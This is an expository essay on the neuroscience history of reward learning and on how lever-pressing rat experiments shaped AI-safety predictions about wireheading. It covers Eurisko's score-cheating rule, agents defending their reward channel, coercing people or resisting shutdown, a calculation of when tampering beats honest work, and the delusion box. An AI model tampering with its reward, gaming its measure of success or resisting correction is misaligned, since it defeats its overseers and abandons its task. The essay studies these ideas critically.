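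Klopf also noticed that a neuron could maximise its excitation in what he called a trivial way, by setting its inhibitory connections to zero and its excitatory ones to their upper limit. This would now be called wireheading. He excluded it because it offered no basis for learning or survival, and designed a rule that changes a connection only in response to what follows firing. A neuron that follows this rule tends towards more excitation but does not search for ways to get it. "Maximiser" therefore describes the rule's effect, and doesn't imply that the neuron would take a shortcut if one existed.

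### What Barto and Sutton kept

In the late 1970s Andrew Barto joined a project at the University of Massachusetts to find out whether Klopf's idea was new and worth pursuing. Richard Sutton, then a graduate student, joined later. Barto (2019) recalls in *Reinforcement Learning* that the idea of a machine that learns from reward was already decades old. In 1948, six years before Olds and Milner's paper on lever-pressing rats, Alan Turing had sketched a machine that tried random actions, kept them after a "pleasure stimulus" and cancelled them after a "pain stimulus". In 1954, the same year as that paper, Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark simulated a network that learned from reward, and Marvin Minsky described another in his doctoral thesis.

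Most researchers then stopped studying trial-and-error learning without noticing. They believed they were still studying it, but their programs learned by comparing each answer with a correct one, like a pupil whose teacher writes the right spelling next to each mistake. In trial-and-error learning, the teacher only gives a score out of ten, and the pupil has to try different spellings to find out which ones raise it. Barto and his colleagues concluded that computer scientists had mostly neglected this kind of learning, and that Klopf was right to return to it.

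They kept Klopf's idea of a learner that tries things and does more of whatever earns a better evaluation. They dropped much of the rest, including his claims that an excited neuron literally is a small amount of pleasure and that nations work on the same principle as neurons. They also made the learner a whole program instead of a cell.

Reward also became a separate signal, a change that matters more for wireheading. Klopf's neuron had no special input for reward, because any excitation counted as reward. He considered this an advance on earlier networks, which had a separate "teacher". In Barto's description of reinforcement learning, a critic produces the reward as a separate number. This lets people tell a program what to achieve without telling it how, but it also creates a single number that stands for success.

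Barto still thinks Klopf may have been right about neurons. He cites a 2018 experiment in which researchers activated a mouse's dopamine neurons whenever a chosen group of other neurons fired in a target pattern. The pattern became more common. The result does not show that each cell learns by itself, and Barto accepts that it has other explanations.

### Learning from a later guess

Rewards often come long after the actions that earned them. A checkers program that wins after forty moves has to work out which moves helped. Arthur Samuel, who wrote such a program in the 1950s, had it score each board position and then adjust that score to match the scores of positions it predicted it would reach later. The program could then improve its scoring before the game was over.

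Sutton developed this into temporal-difference learning, in which a program corrects an earlier prediction using a later one. Suppose a football fan gives her team a 50% chance of winning at kick-off and 80% at half-time. She already has reason to think her first estimate was too low, without waiting for the result. If the team then loses, she corrects the half-time estimate too.

In 1983 Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson used the method to balance a pole on a moving cart. The only feedback was a penalty when the pole fell. One part of the program, the critic, learned to predict the penalty, and another part, the actor, chose how to push the cart. Any change in the critic's prediction after a push served as an immediate grade for that push, so the actor could learn while the pole was still up as well as when it fell.

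Barto was surprised to find that Samuel's and Sutton's methods were both closely related to dynamic programming, which the mathematician Richard Bellman had developed in the 1950s for planning sequences of decisions. Dynamic programming usually works backwards from the last decision, but temporal-difference learning gets a similar result by working forwards through many attempts, so a program can learn while it acts.

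### Light, then juice

The temporal-difference error is:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the value the learner predicted for its previous situation, and V(s′) is the value it predicts for the new one. As before, γ discounts the future. The learner adds a fraction of δ, set by the learning rate, to V(s). This raises V(s) when things turn out better than predicted (positive δ) and lowers it when they turn out worse (negative δ).

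Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable moments and a drop of juice worth 1 always follows. Let γ be 1 and the learning rate 0.5. The time before the light has a value of about 0, because no cue precedes the light.

| Trial | Value of light before trial | Error when light comes on | Error when juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | 1 | 0 |
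| Then juice withheld | 1 | 1 | −1 |

On the first trial, the juice is completely unexpected and produces a positive error. By the end of training, that error occurs when the light appears, and the juice produces no error because the learner fully expects it. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is negative.

Wolfram Schultz's laboratory found the same pattern in monkeys. Dopamine neurons fired in a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a cue predicted juice, the neurons responded to the cue instead of the juice. When the experimenters withheld the juice, the neurons' firing briefly dropped below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due. In 1993 Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski had already modelled how a brain could use a widely broadcast chemical signal to predict reward, with a bee choosing between blue and yellow flowers as their example.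 *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) brought together the theory and the monkey recordings.

Barto stresses that computer scientists had developed the algorithm without knowing how dopamine neurons behave. The match is more impressive because they could not have adjusted the equation to fit the recordings. The recordings are also further evidence against the idea that dopamine is pleasure, since a monkey presumably still enjoys juice that it expects, but its dopamine neurons no longer fire a burst when the juice arrives.

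Many theories could explain the same three qualitative patterns, so later researchers tested quantitative predictions. If a learner updates its prediction by a fixed fraction of each error, the prediction is a weighted average of past rewards. With a learning rate of 0.5, the latest reward has a weight of 0.5, the one before it 0.25 and the one before that 0.125. The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience*, from Samuel Gershman's laboratory, describes a 2005 study by Bayer and Glimcher that found this kind of exponential decline in the influence of past rewards on dopamine neurons' responses. In 2015, Eshel and colleagues showed that the neurons subtract the expected reward from the actual one, as in the equation, rather than dividing one by the other.

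### From correlation to cause

These recordings show that dopamine tracks the error, but not that animals learn from it. The best test uses an effect called blocking. Suppose a rat has learned that a tone predicts food. The experimenter then presents the tone and a light together, followed by the same food. The rat learns little about the light because the tone already predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from.

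In 2001, Waelti and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons during a blocking experiment. The neurons responded strongly to reward after a pair of cues when neither cue yet predicted it, but not when one of the cues already did.

Steinberg and colleagues (2013), in *A causal link between prediction errors, dopamine neurons and learning*, then supplied the missing error artificially. They taught rats that one cue predicted sugar water and then added a second cue, as in ordinary blocking. In some rats, they used light to activate dopamine neurons as the sugar water arrived. When they later presented the second cue alone, these rats went to look for sugar water more than the others did. The same stimulation at other times did not have this effect. *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* notes that stimulating dopamine neurons also kept rats responding for longer when the experimenters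 stopped the reward or replaced the sugar water with plain water.

This is strong evidence that a burst of dopamine can cause learning, but it does not quite prove that the burst is an error signal. If the stimulation acted as extra reward, the rats would have received more than they expected, and the brain's own error signal could have caused the learning. The maze experiment with mice unable to make dopamine also suggests that not all learning depends on it.

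### What an electrode does to such a learner

The effect of an electrode depends heavily on whether its current acts as a reward or as a prediction error. If the current acts like a large but otherwise ordinary reward, worth 10, the value of pressing the lever rises towards 10 and levels off. Once the rat predicts the current perfectly, the error is zero, and the rat's preference for the lever is strong but stable.

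Suppose instead that the current produces the error signal directly. David Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, built a model of addictive drugs on this idea. A drug such as cocaine raises dopamine by its chemical action, however well the user predicts it. Redish represented this with an extra term, D:

δ = max(r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D)

The error on taking the drug can never be smaller than D. With D at 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, the value of taking the drug rises by at least 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 every time, without limit. An ordinary reward of 1 behaves very differently:

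| Visits | Value of ordinary reward of 1 | Value of drug with no natural reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 50 |

The drug starts out less attractive than the ordinary reward, overtakes it within about 20 visits and then becomes much more attractive. In this model, addicts eventually prefer the drug to any alternative and will put up with almost anything to get it.

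The predicted value grows without limit only because Redish set a minimum on the prediction error. If the drug merely added D to the usual error, the value would rise to r + D, where the error is zero, and stay there. Whether runaway growth occurs therefore depends on whether the brain can learn to cancel the drug's effect.

Redish pointed out that if cocaine always produces a positive error, as in his model, it should never allow blocking, because there would always be something left to learn. Panlilio and colleagues (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, tested this in rats that worked for cocaine. Some rats first learned to associate one cue with the drug, and then received the drug with both that cue and a second one. They learned less about the second cue than rats without the earlier training. Blocking occurred with cocaine, much as it does with food, which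 is hard to reconcile with the model's claim that prediction cannot cancel the error cocaine produces.

Cocaine takes time to reach the brain, so results with it might not apply to an electrode or a laser, which acts immediately. But the mice in Geneva that never came to prefer weak laser stimulation to fat are evidence against the model even for immediate stimulation. If each stimulation had added a fixed amount to the value of the laser, those mice should eventually have preferred it.

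The model also does not quite fit the behavior of Olds's first lever-pressing rat, which stopped after seven unrewarded presses. After its roughly 300 rewarded presses, the value in the example would be at least 15. Each unrewarded press reduces the value by a tenth, so seven would leave at least 7, still far above an ordinary reward of 1. This objection is weaker, because a learner with a higher learning rate would give up faster. Even so, a simple learner with a hugely inflated value should usually be slow to quit.

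Redish's model is still useful for illustrating what could happen to a learner if something interfered with its error signal and nothing corrected for it. It also shows that "hijacking the reward system" can mean different things. Inflating a reward produces a strong but stable preference, while an error that nothing can cancel produces a preference that keeps growing.

### A disgusting taste becomes attractive

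Berridge has long argued that the learning account is incomplete. On that account, a cue attracts an animal because of the value the cue has gained from past rewards. In his theory of incentive salience, the attraction also depends on the animal's current state, so it can change before the animal learns anything new.

His best evidence is an experiment with salt. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats that a metal lever predicted a squirt of extremely salty water into the mouth. (This is Mike Robinson, not Terry Robinson of the addiction theory.) The rats found the taste disgusting and learned to turn away when the lever appeared. The researchers then used drugs to deplete the rats' bodies of salt, a state the rats had never experienced. When the lever next appeared, the rats ran to it, sniffed it and gnawed it,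 before they had tasted the salt again.

A simple temporal-difference learner could not do this. If it has given the lever a value of −1, it can change that value only after a new error, and none has occurred because it hasn't yet tasted salt in its new condition. It should therefore avoid the lever at first and gradually learn to approach it over further tastings.

In *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) proposed adding a factor, κ, for the animal's current state. In the simplest version, κ multiplies the learned reward, so a hungry animal might find a food cue twice as attractive. Multiplying by a positive number can't make a negative value positive, so for cases like salt they proposed adding a term that depends on κ, which can raise a negative value above zero.

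The experiment rules out stored values as the only source of attraction. It is less of a problem for a model-based learner, which could predict salt from the lever and then work out how good salt would be now. The rats had never needed salt before, so such a learner would also need a built-in way of judging salt by the body's needs. That is quite plausible for an animal whose ancestors sometimes ran short of salt.

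The experiment also does not refute the recordings from dopamine neurons. Dopamine could carry a prediction error that an animal uses to learn about cues and also make cues more attractive when they appear, and neither role requires the animal to enjoy anything. There is good evidence for both roles, since Steinberg's rat experiment supports the role in learning and the rats that stopped seeking food without dopamine support the role in motivation.

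### Is electrical reward simply dopamine?

To apply this to Olds's rats, we need to know whether the current worked through dopamine. Pallikaras and Shizgal (2022) argue in *Dopamine and Beyond* that current in the medial forebrain bundle mostly did not work that way.

In the 1960s, new staining methods showed that many self-stimulation sites lay along the paths of fibres that carry dopamine and related messengers. This suggested that the current was rewarding because it excited dopamine fibres directly. Behavioural experiments later showed how quickly the fibres responsible for the reward recover between pulses, how fast they conduct and in which direction. These fibres are fast, have an insulating coat and carry signals towards the back of the brain, whereas the dopamine fibres of rats are thin, slow and uninsulated, and run the other way.

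Researchers kept the dopamine explanation by proposing that the fast fibres might excite dopamine neurons, so that the current activates them indirectly. This would explain why drugs that affect dopamine change self-stimulation, and why animals work so similarly for electrical stimulation and for light that activates dopamine neurons.

Shizgal's group tested this by varying both the strength of the stimulation and the work required to get it. A drug can change the results in two ways. It may make a weak stimulus as good as a stronger one used to be, which means that it acts before the brain converts the firing of neurons into a reward of a particular size. Or it may make rats willing to do more work for the same stimulus, which means that it acts at or after that conversion.

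When rats worked for light that activated their dopamine neurons, a drug that keeps dopamine active for longer changed both the effective strength of the stimulation and how much work the rats would do for it. The conversion must therefore happen after the dopamine neurons. If the signal from electrical stimulation also passed through those neurons, drugs that affect dopamine should have changed its effective strength too. In 27 of 32 rats across four studies, the drugs did not change its effective strength. They mainly changed how much work the rats would do.

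Pallikaras and Shizgal conclude that the current's main signal travels along a separate path that joins the dopamine path further on. In support, rats could still learn simple movements to earn the current after extensive damage to the forebrain areas that receive dopamine, and large lesions of the nucleus accumbens had little effect on how rewarding the current was. The conclusion comes from the group that proposed the model, and nobody has yet identified the fast fibres, but the measurements are a serious problem for the older explanation. Dopamine may still affect how hard a rat will work, which fits Wise's finding that rats stop pressing when pimozide blocks dopamine.

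The comparison between Olds's rat and a program with a corrupted error signal is therefore looser than it looks. The electrode's current may reach the systems that control pursuit by a route with no obvious counterpart in temporal-difference learning. A mouse that presses a lever to shine light on its dopamine neurons is a better match for the program.

### The argument in 2025 and 2026

In 2019 Barto described the prediction-error account of dopamine bursts as "almost universally accepted". Jeong and colleagues (2022) directly challenged it in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, which proposed that animals learn by working backwards from a reward to its likely causes. In their model, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning and does not carry a temporal-difference error.

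Qian and colleagues (2025) compared the two accounts in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. Mice learned that an odour predicted a reward, and then received extra rewards between trials. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less in response to the odour and their dopamine response to it shrank. Neither response changed when a different odour preceded the extra rewards.

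The temporal-difference equation can explain this difference, but the backward-looking model cannot. Unannounced rewards raise the value of the waiting period. If that value rises from 0 to 0.4 while the odour's value stays at 1, the error when the odour appears falls from 1 to 0.6. When a cue announces the rewards, the cue gains the value instead, and the value of the waiting period doesn't change. Gershman was one of the researchers, so this evidence comes from one side of the dispute, but the experiment was a fair test that could have favoured the other side.

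Burke and colleagues (2026) also report strong evidence for the challengers in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*. They gave one group of mice a tenth as many cue-reward pairings as another over the same total time. The first group learned about ten times as much from each pairing, so both groups learned equally well overall. A standard temporal-difference learner corrects a fixed fraction of each error, so it should learn far more overall when pairings are more frequent. A modeller could make the learning rate depend on the time between rewards, but the original theory gives no reason to do so.

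Other dopamine signals may not concern reward. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine in the tail of the striatum, a region towards the back of the forebrain, while mice chose between two responses to sounds. The signal there reflected the difference between the movement a mouse made and the movement it usually made in that situation. It appears to strengthen the habit of repeating an action, whether or not the action is rewarded. Brain stimulation that produced this signal after every lever press could, in principle, keep an animal pressing for something it neither wanted nor liked.

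## Which predictions about AI were drawn from the rats?

Writers on AI have used the lever-pressing rats to introduce five predictions about an agent that can reach its own reward channel:

1. It will seize the channel and give itself reward.
2. It will neglect everything else.
3. Once it has its reward, it will become passive.
4. It will defend its source of reward against people.
5. If its goals concern the world and not the reward signal, it will refuse to tamper.

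The rat experiments support at most parts of the first two predictions. The rest came from science fiction, an odd program at Stanford, and arguments about what it means to maximise a number.

### The word comes from fiction

Science-fiction writers wrote about the electrodes long before AI researchers did. The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies* (2021), an essay by a computational neuroscientist and a historian, collects early examples. In 1963 Isaac Asimov feared that electrodes might lead to an "addiction to end all addictions". Herbert W. Franke's novel *The Orchid Cage*, from the same year, depicts machines built to maximise human happiness that reduce people to disembodied pleasure centres. In 1964 the Polish writer Stanisław Lem compared Olds's rats to people at the cinema and Disneyland. He thought whole civilisations might shut themselves away in virtual pleasures, which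 could explain why astronomers have found no aliens.

Larry Niven coined "wirehead" in his 1969 story "Death by Ecstasy" for a person with an implant that sends current to the brain's pleasure centers. Niven's wireheads usually die because they stop looking after themselves. In his stories, he explains the implant by describing a version of the rat experiments in which the rats press the lever until they die.

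The word "wirehead" began as a name for a person, and it already implied fatal neglect. By 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro was applying it to machines, writing that AIs would work hard to avoid becoming wireheads. Its meaning has since become much wider. Yampolskiy's 2014 survey of the problem, *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, counts forging money, cheating in exams and having sex with contraception as human forms of wireheading. The Next Web uses the word for a program in a boat-racing game that went round in circles collecting items instead of finishing the course. That program was reward hacking, but it did not tamper with its reward channel.

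### Seizing the reward

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, warned in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that if we could take control of our pleasure systems, we could have the pleasure of success without achieving anything, "And that would be the end of everything." His warning was about people and didn't mention rats. He also thought that pleasure, like pain, works by making it hard to think of anything else. A mind that took control of its own pleasure would presumably neglect the rest of its life too.

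In *The Self*, a draft chapter of another book, Minsky (2005) later explained how this might happen. He argues that a mind able to change how it works would risk destroying itself. A part of the mind that controlled pleasure and pain might make its owner stop sleeping, work to death or starve. A part that controlled how the mind gives credit for success could make itself grow without limit. Minsky suggests that brains may have evolved many partly separate systems to prevent this. The popular story about the rats also involves starvation, but Minsky reaches it by thinking about how to build a mind.

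More than twenty years earlier, a program had produced something like the runaway credit that he described. Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko at Stanford to discover useful rules of thumb, and it was good enough to win a national war-game tournament in 1981. It gave each rule a score for its worth, up to 1,000. In *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), the journalist George Johnson describes a new rule that had "learned how to cheat". Its worth kept rising although it did nothing useful, because it looked for the most valuable new concepts and listed itself as their creator.

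The rule reached a score of 999. Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent because Eurisko's rules could change any part of its code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually put some of the code at a protected level that the rules could not modify.

Eurisko made new rules by altering old ones, and one of them happened to raise its own score by changing an input to that score. Nothing suggests that the rule was designed to gain credit. Later descriptions are more colourful. Omohundro called it a "parasite", rules of this kind have been compared to viruses on LessWrong, and Yampolskiy lists it as a case of wireheading. It is a real example of a program corrupting its own measure of success, but it did not come from the research on rats.

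Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, predicted that a system with a button that gives it reward would quickly learn to simulate a press of the button, or take over part of its surroundings to get the same effect. He opens his survey with Olds and Milner, but his two historical examples of wireheading by machines both come from Eurisko, and he calls such examples very rare. Later he writes that simple AIs, such as the reinforcement agents of the time, "do wirehead". He had theory to support this, but no experiments. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had argued that a reinforcement-learning agent would use a "delusion box", a device that lets it control what it observes, because its reward is part of what it observes.

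*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, makes the same prediction without relying on animal experiments. It argues that a computer has to calculate the reward somewhere, so an agent with enough influence over its surroundings could interfere with the calculation. For example, an agent that plays a board game could tamper with the sensor that counts its score. The paper calls this wireheading.

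### Passive or on guard?

Yampolskiy reports that some people expect any system able to understand and change itself to stop doing what we want, because it could get its reward directly. If they are right, nobody would have a reason to pay for such machines, and wireheading would mostly be a financial problem for investors.

Eurisko apparently failed in this way too. Yampolskiy quotes Lenat as saying that he often left the program running overnight and came in to find it "dead". It had changed its rules so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, and then avoided errors by doing nothing for the rest of the night.

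A rat at a lever is harmless mainly because it is a small animal in a box, where pressing the lever is the only way to get the current, and less because it is too busy to bother anyone. Olds's rats weren't passive; they pressed thousands of times an hour and crossed an electrified grid to reach the next lever. Passive bliss better describes one of the monkeys that the researcher John Lilly stimulated. According to The Next Web, Lilly reported in 1961 that the monkey had grown fat from inactivity while preoccupied with its lever.

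Unlike a rat, a capable agent could work out that people might switch it off or disconnect its reward, and act to stop them. Yampolskiy attributes this prediction to a 2011 paper by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A system might subdue or kill everyone to get unchallenged control of its reward channel. It would be maximising its expected reward exactly as its programmers intended, not malfunctioning.

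Yampolskiy, citing Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), argues that hiding the reward function from a superintelligent system would probably backfire. The system might break through the protection or get someone else to do it. If it realised that its designers had deliberately limited its access, it might try to influence them by any means it could.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar prediction in *Superintelligence* (2014). As an essay in The Next Web summarises it, an agent that gives itself reward might use all its abilities for "reducing the risk of future disruption" to the source of that reward. The essay calls such an agent a "super-junkie", but notes that its bliss might not come with the stupor that makes a human addict unproductive. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* adds that when a person supplies the reward, an agent may have reason to coerce or harm that person.

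An agent might also keep working because no amount of reward is enough. Yampolskiy describes a machine that converts the matter of the universe into computer memory to store an ever larger number as its reward. Such a machine would be dangerous even if nobody threatened to turn it off.

According to AISafety.info, an AI that sets its reward to the maximum could be benign if it then simply stops, but could be a serious problem if it is powerful and acts to make sure that nobody interrupts it. Which outcome is more likely depends partly on whether the agent cares about future reward as well as current reward. The rat experiments can't show which is more likely, because the rats never faced an opponent or had a chance to protect the lever.

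Human patients come closer than the rats to defending their reward. B-19 protested when Heath took his buttons away, and Portenoy's patient demanded her stimulator back after short breaks. But she had also begged her family to limit her access, so even her case is mixed evidence. The writers who predict that machines will defend their reward don't seem to have cited either patient as evidence.

### Agents that would refuse

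Some researchers doubted that capable machines would tamper with their reward. Omohundro argued in 2008 that a machine whose goal is to win chess games would not just increase its own count of wins, because it would foresee that this wins no games. Daniel Dewey and Bill Hibbard made related arguments in 2011 about agents that judge their plans by what happens in the world.

In Yudkowsky's version, also from 2011, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he doesn't want people to die and knows that taking it would make him more likely to kill them. Hibbard likewise pointed out that most people avoid drugs once they understand how powerfully those drugs change their goals. These writers compare a capable agent to someone who turns down the electrode, so the rats are useful to them only as a contrast.

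Yampolskiy wrote that this had become the consensus about sufficiently advanced machines, but he wasn't convinced. Nobody tells a real agent exactly what a pill does, and it can't predict every consequence of changing itself. Yampolskiy concluded that even if a superintelligent machine misjudged only one such change in a hundred, it would go wrong as soon as someone turned it on, because it makes trillions of decisions a second.

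He calculates as if every decision were about self-modification. A person makes many choices in a day but hardly ever has to decide whether to have brain surgery. A machine might also consider changing its reward function very rarely, or take much more care when it did. Still, one mistake could be enough if it left the machine with no wish to undo it, so the objection has some force even without trillions of such decisions.

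Yampolskiy also asks why some people wirehead, by which he mostly means taking drugs, if intelligent agents are supposed to refuse. He answers that people have no explicit reward function and pick up their goals more or less arbitrarily. Those deeply committed to a cause are less likely to use drugs, while those with no great purpose will trade any goal for a large enough reward. He supports this with a finding that more intelligent people are more likely to experiment with drugs because, he says, minds without a fixed goal explore. But the finding also fits a simpler idea, that intelligence doesn't protect anyone from wireheading. If that is also true of machines, making them smarter won't be enough to make them refuse, and the prediction depends on giving them the right kind of goal.

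### What the rats contributed

The table shows what the rat experiments added to each prediction. The dates are those of the works discussed here, and other people may have had the same ideas earlier.

| Prediction | Who made it | What the rats contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Seize the reward channel | Minsky, 1986 (about people); Yampolskiy, 2014; Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Mostly illustration |
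| Neglect everything else | Asimov, 1963, and Niven, 1969 (about people); Yampolskiy, 2014 | Some evidence |
| Become passive | A view that Yampolskiy reported in 2014 | A misleading illustration |
| Defend the source against people | Yudkowsky, 2011; Bostrom, 2014 | Only a name |
| Refuse to tamper | Omohundro, 2008; Dewey, Hibbard and Yudkowsky, 2011 | Only a name |

The rats are some evidence that an animal will keep using a direct source of reward once it has found one. They don't show that an agent will seize its reward channel, as the prediction claims, because the experimenters had already connected the lever for them. The woman who tampered with her stimulator is a closer match to that prediction.

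The experiments provide the most evidence about neglect, because several made animals choose between stimulation and something else they needed or liked. Some animals, such as the rats that starved themselves in 1965, neglected important needs under some conditions, but many others did not.

Yampolskiy states his predictions about machines with far fewer caveats. In one, a program that can edit its own rewards raises the reward for an action from one point to 10, then 100, then a million. Eventually it stops doing useful work and spends all its time raising its rewards. The rat experiments don't show that a program would do this.

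### How the experiment changed in retelling

The claims about neglect seem stronger than they are partly because so many people have misreported the experiment. They don't even agree on how the rats died. Yampolskiy writes that self-stimulation "completely displaced all interest in sex, sleep, food and water" and led to an early death. AISafety.info more cautiously says only that some of the rats kept pressing, but it also says they died of hunger or thirst.

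An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by Alexey Turchin and a co-author gives two versions of the rat story. In the first, the rats die of exhaustion, although the essay adds that experimenters often stopped before this point to examine the brains. In the second, a few paragraphs later, a rat presses a lever for drips of cocaine until it starves or dies. The essay cites Olds and Milner's 1954 paper for both versions, but that paper reported on electric current, not cocaine. Rats with unlimited cocaine did die in large numbers in Bozarth and Wise's 1985 experiment. The essay also says that the term "wireheading" was first used to describe the rat experiments, an account that leaves out Niven.

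The story spread to other species too. According to The Next Web, a dolphin left alone with its switch was rumoured to have "delighted himself to death" in a single night. The dolphin was part of Lilly's research, and it more likely died because he used a hammer to insert the electrode.

The Next Web's essay is closer to the record than the other retellings. It treats the starving rats as a rumour that arose after the original experiments, but it slightly overstates the case by saying that no rats died in them. Olds's first rat died during testing, and the experimenters killed the later ones to examine their brains, though none is known to have starved at the lever. The essay also credits a 1971 study with showing self-starvation, which Routtenberg and Lindy had already reported in 1965.

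Most of these mistakes make the reward seem more powerful by leaving out the conditions. The claim that rats press until they die makes fatal neglect sound like a general law of reward, so a reader who doesn't know about the one-hour feeding schedule has no reason to ask what comparable conditions would make a program abandon its task.

### Did anyone use "wanting" and "liking"?

Niven's story and *The Society of Mind* came out before 1989, when Berridge and his colleagues published their first results from rats without dopamine. Later writers could have used this research, but Yampolskiy's long reference list includes none of it. He writes that people believe direct stimulation to be the most pleasurable experience possible, and that our appetite for pure pleasure seems insatiable. By 2014 there was good reason to doubt both claims. He also cites Heath's 1963 paper as an example of successful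 human wireheading, although Heath concluded in it that patients often press for reasons other than pleasure. Yampolskiy is more cautious about machines, and says he knows of no way to make a computer feel pleasure or pain.

Turchin mentions that humans have two connected systems, roughly for "wanting" and "liking", but then goes back to writing about the "pleasure center". The Next Web explains the distinction properly, including that the rats may have felt craving without enjoyment, but doesn't discuss what this would change about the predictions for AI.

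Minsky reached a similar view of pleasure by a different route. In his 2005 draft he called it a "suitcase-name" for several processes, including satisfaction, relief, learning and the silencing of objections. He illustrated the last with someone who likes a thing so much that they do it despite knowing it could be bad for them. According to the description of *Cognitive Architectures*, his course at MIT later used a reading by M. A. Bozarth, Wise's partner in the cocaine experiment, for a class on the brain's pleasure systems.

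The omission does little harm to most of the predictions, since "wanting" alone could drive an animal to seize a reward channel, defend it and neglect everything else. It does more harm to the prediction of passivity, which assumes that a wirehead becomes content and stays that way. An animal that wants the current without much liking it may never be content. The research therefore makes the blissful, harmless wirehead an even less accurate picture of the rats. Portenoy's anxious patient, who turned the current up again every few minutes, may be a better one.

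### Were the rats necessary?

People imagined direct brain stimulation well before 1954. The Next Web notes that in the 1930s the novelist Olaf Stapledon wrote about a civilisation that collapses after inventing skullcaps that stimulate "brain-centers" to produce ecstasy. In 1948, Alan Turing sketched a machine trained by pleasure and pain signals. Anyone who combined these ideas could have asked what would happen if such a machine controlled its own pleasure signal.

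Later, people found versions of the problem by studying machines and learning rules. In 1972 Klopf saw from his own theory that a neuron could trivially maximise its excitation by resetting its connections. Lenat discovered Eurisko's cheating rule by checking why its score was so high. Neither relied on the rat experiments to see that a learner might score well without doing anything useful.

*Reinforcement and Reward*, a section of Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, describes the Snarc, a machine he had built that learned from reward. It had forty simple parts connected more or less at random. After each success, a reward made the connections it had just used more likely to work the same way again. The machine soon learned easy mazes but never managed hard problems, because each reward strengthened the bad decisions along the way as well as the good ones. Minsky concluded that such indiscriminate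 reward could not teach a machine to solve hard problems. His worry about minds that seize their own pleasure therefore didn't come from a belief that simple reward training would produce powerful machines.

The rats probably made the predictions easier to think of and to believe, though the predictions didn't logically depend on them. Stapledon's skullcaps were fiction and Turing's machine was a sketch, but the rat experiments showed that a real animal would work for a brain signal that brought it nothing else. The experiments also had features that needn't apply to a machine, such as intense pleasure, a lever installed by someone else, and a subject too weak to cause trouble.

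Turing's machine has none of these features, so it is a cleaner starting point for thinking about AI. It keeps whatever action came before a pleasure signal but doesn't need to look for other ways to get the signal, whereas an agent that seizes or defends its reward must look for them.

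## What does theory say a reward-maximising agent would do with access to its reward?

An agent that always chooses the plan with the highest expected total reward will tamper with its reward channel whenever it expects tampering to yield more reward than doing the intended task. This follows from the definition of the agent, so the argument doesn't depend on the rat experiments. Whether training on reward produces such an agent is a separate question.

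### When tampering pays

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.7 per step for doing its intended task. It could instead spend one step without reward tampering with its reward channel, and then receive the maximum reward of 1 at every later step.

| Steps the agent plans for | Total from honest work | Total from rigging |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 10 | 7 | 9 |
| 100 | 70 | 99 |

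An agent that looks three steps ahead works honestly, but only because cheating takes one step without reward and the agent can't make up for that loss in time. If it looks four or more steps ahead, it cheats. An agent that plans indefinitely but discounts later rewards by a factor of γ per step cheats whenever γ is above 0.7.

Raising the reward for honest work means the agent must plan further ahead before rigging gives it more in total. If honest work gives 0.95 a step, rigging is better once the agent plans for more than 20 steps. Unless honest work already gives the maximum reward, an agent that plans far enough ahead would gain by rigging.

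This supports the prediction that an agent will seize its reward channel if it plans far enough ahead and knows how. It also supports the prediction that the agent will then neglect its task, because once the channel gives a reward of 1 whatever the agent does, more work adds no reward.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) made the argument more general with a delusion box, which sits between an agent and the world. At each step the agent sends the box a short program that determines how the box changes what the agent observes. At first the box changes nothing.

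Their agent is based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the best average result. No computer could run it, but theorists can use it to study what an agent with unlimited ability to reason would do.

The agent's reward is part of what it observes, so it can tell the box to replace every reward with 1. It doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let p be the probability that it does, and r̄ the average reward the agent expects per step without using it:

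- Using the box is worth at least p a step, because it pays 1 if it exists.
- Not using it is worth at most p × r̄ + (1 − p) a step, if we generously assume that honest work pays the full 1 in a world without a box.

The agent will use the box once p, its probability that the box exists, exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), and perhaps sooner. If honest work earns a reward of r̄ = 0.7, that threshold is about 77%. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

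Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls Ring and Orseau's delusion box a precise analogy to Olds and Milner's experiment, because in both cases the subject's own action increases its reward. Ring and Orseau put the box in the agent's world and assumed that the agent had explored enough to know about it, much as Olds and Milner connected the lever for their rats. Ring and Orseau's result therefore shows that a reward maximiser would tamper with its reward if it knew how, but not that it would discover how.

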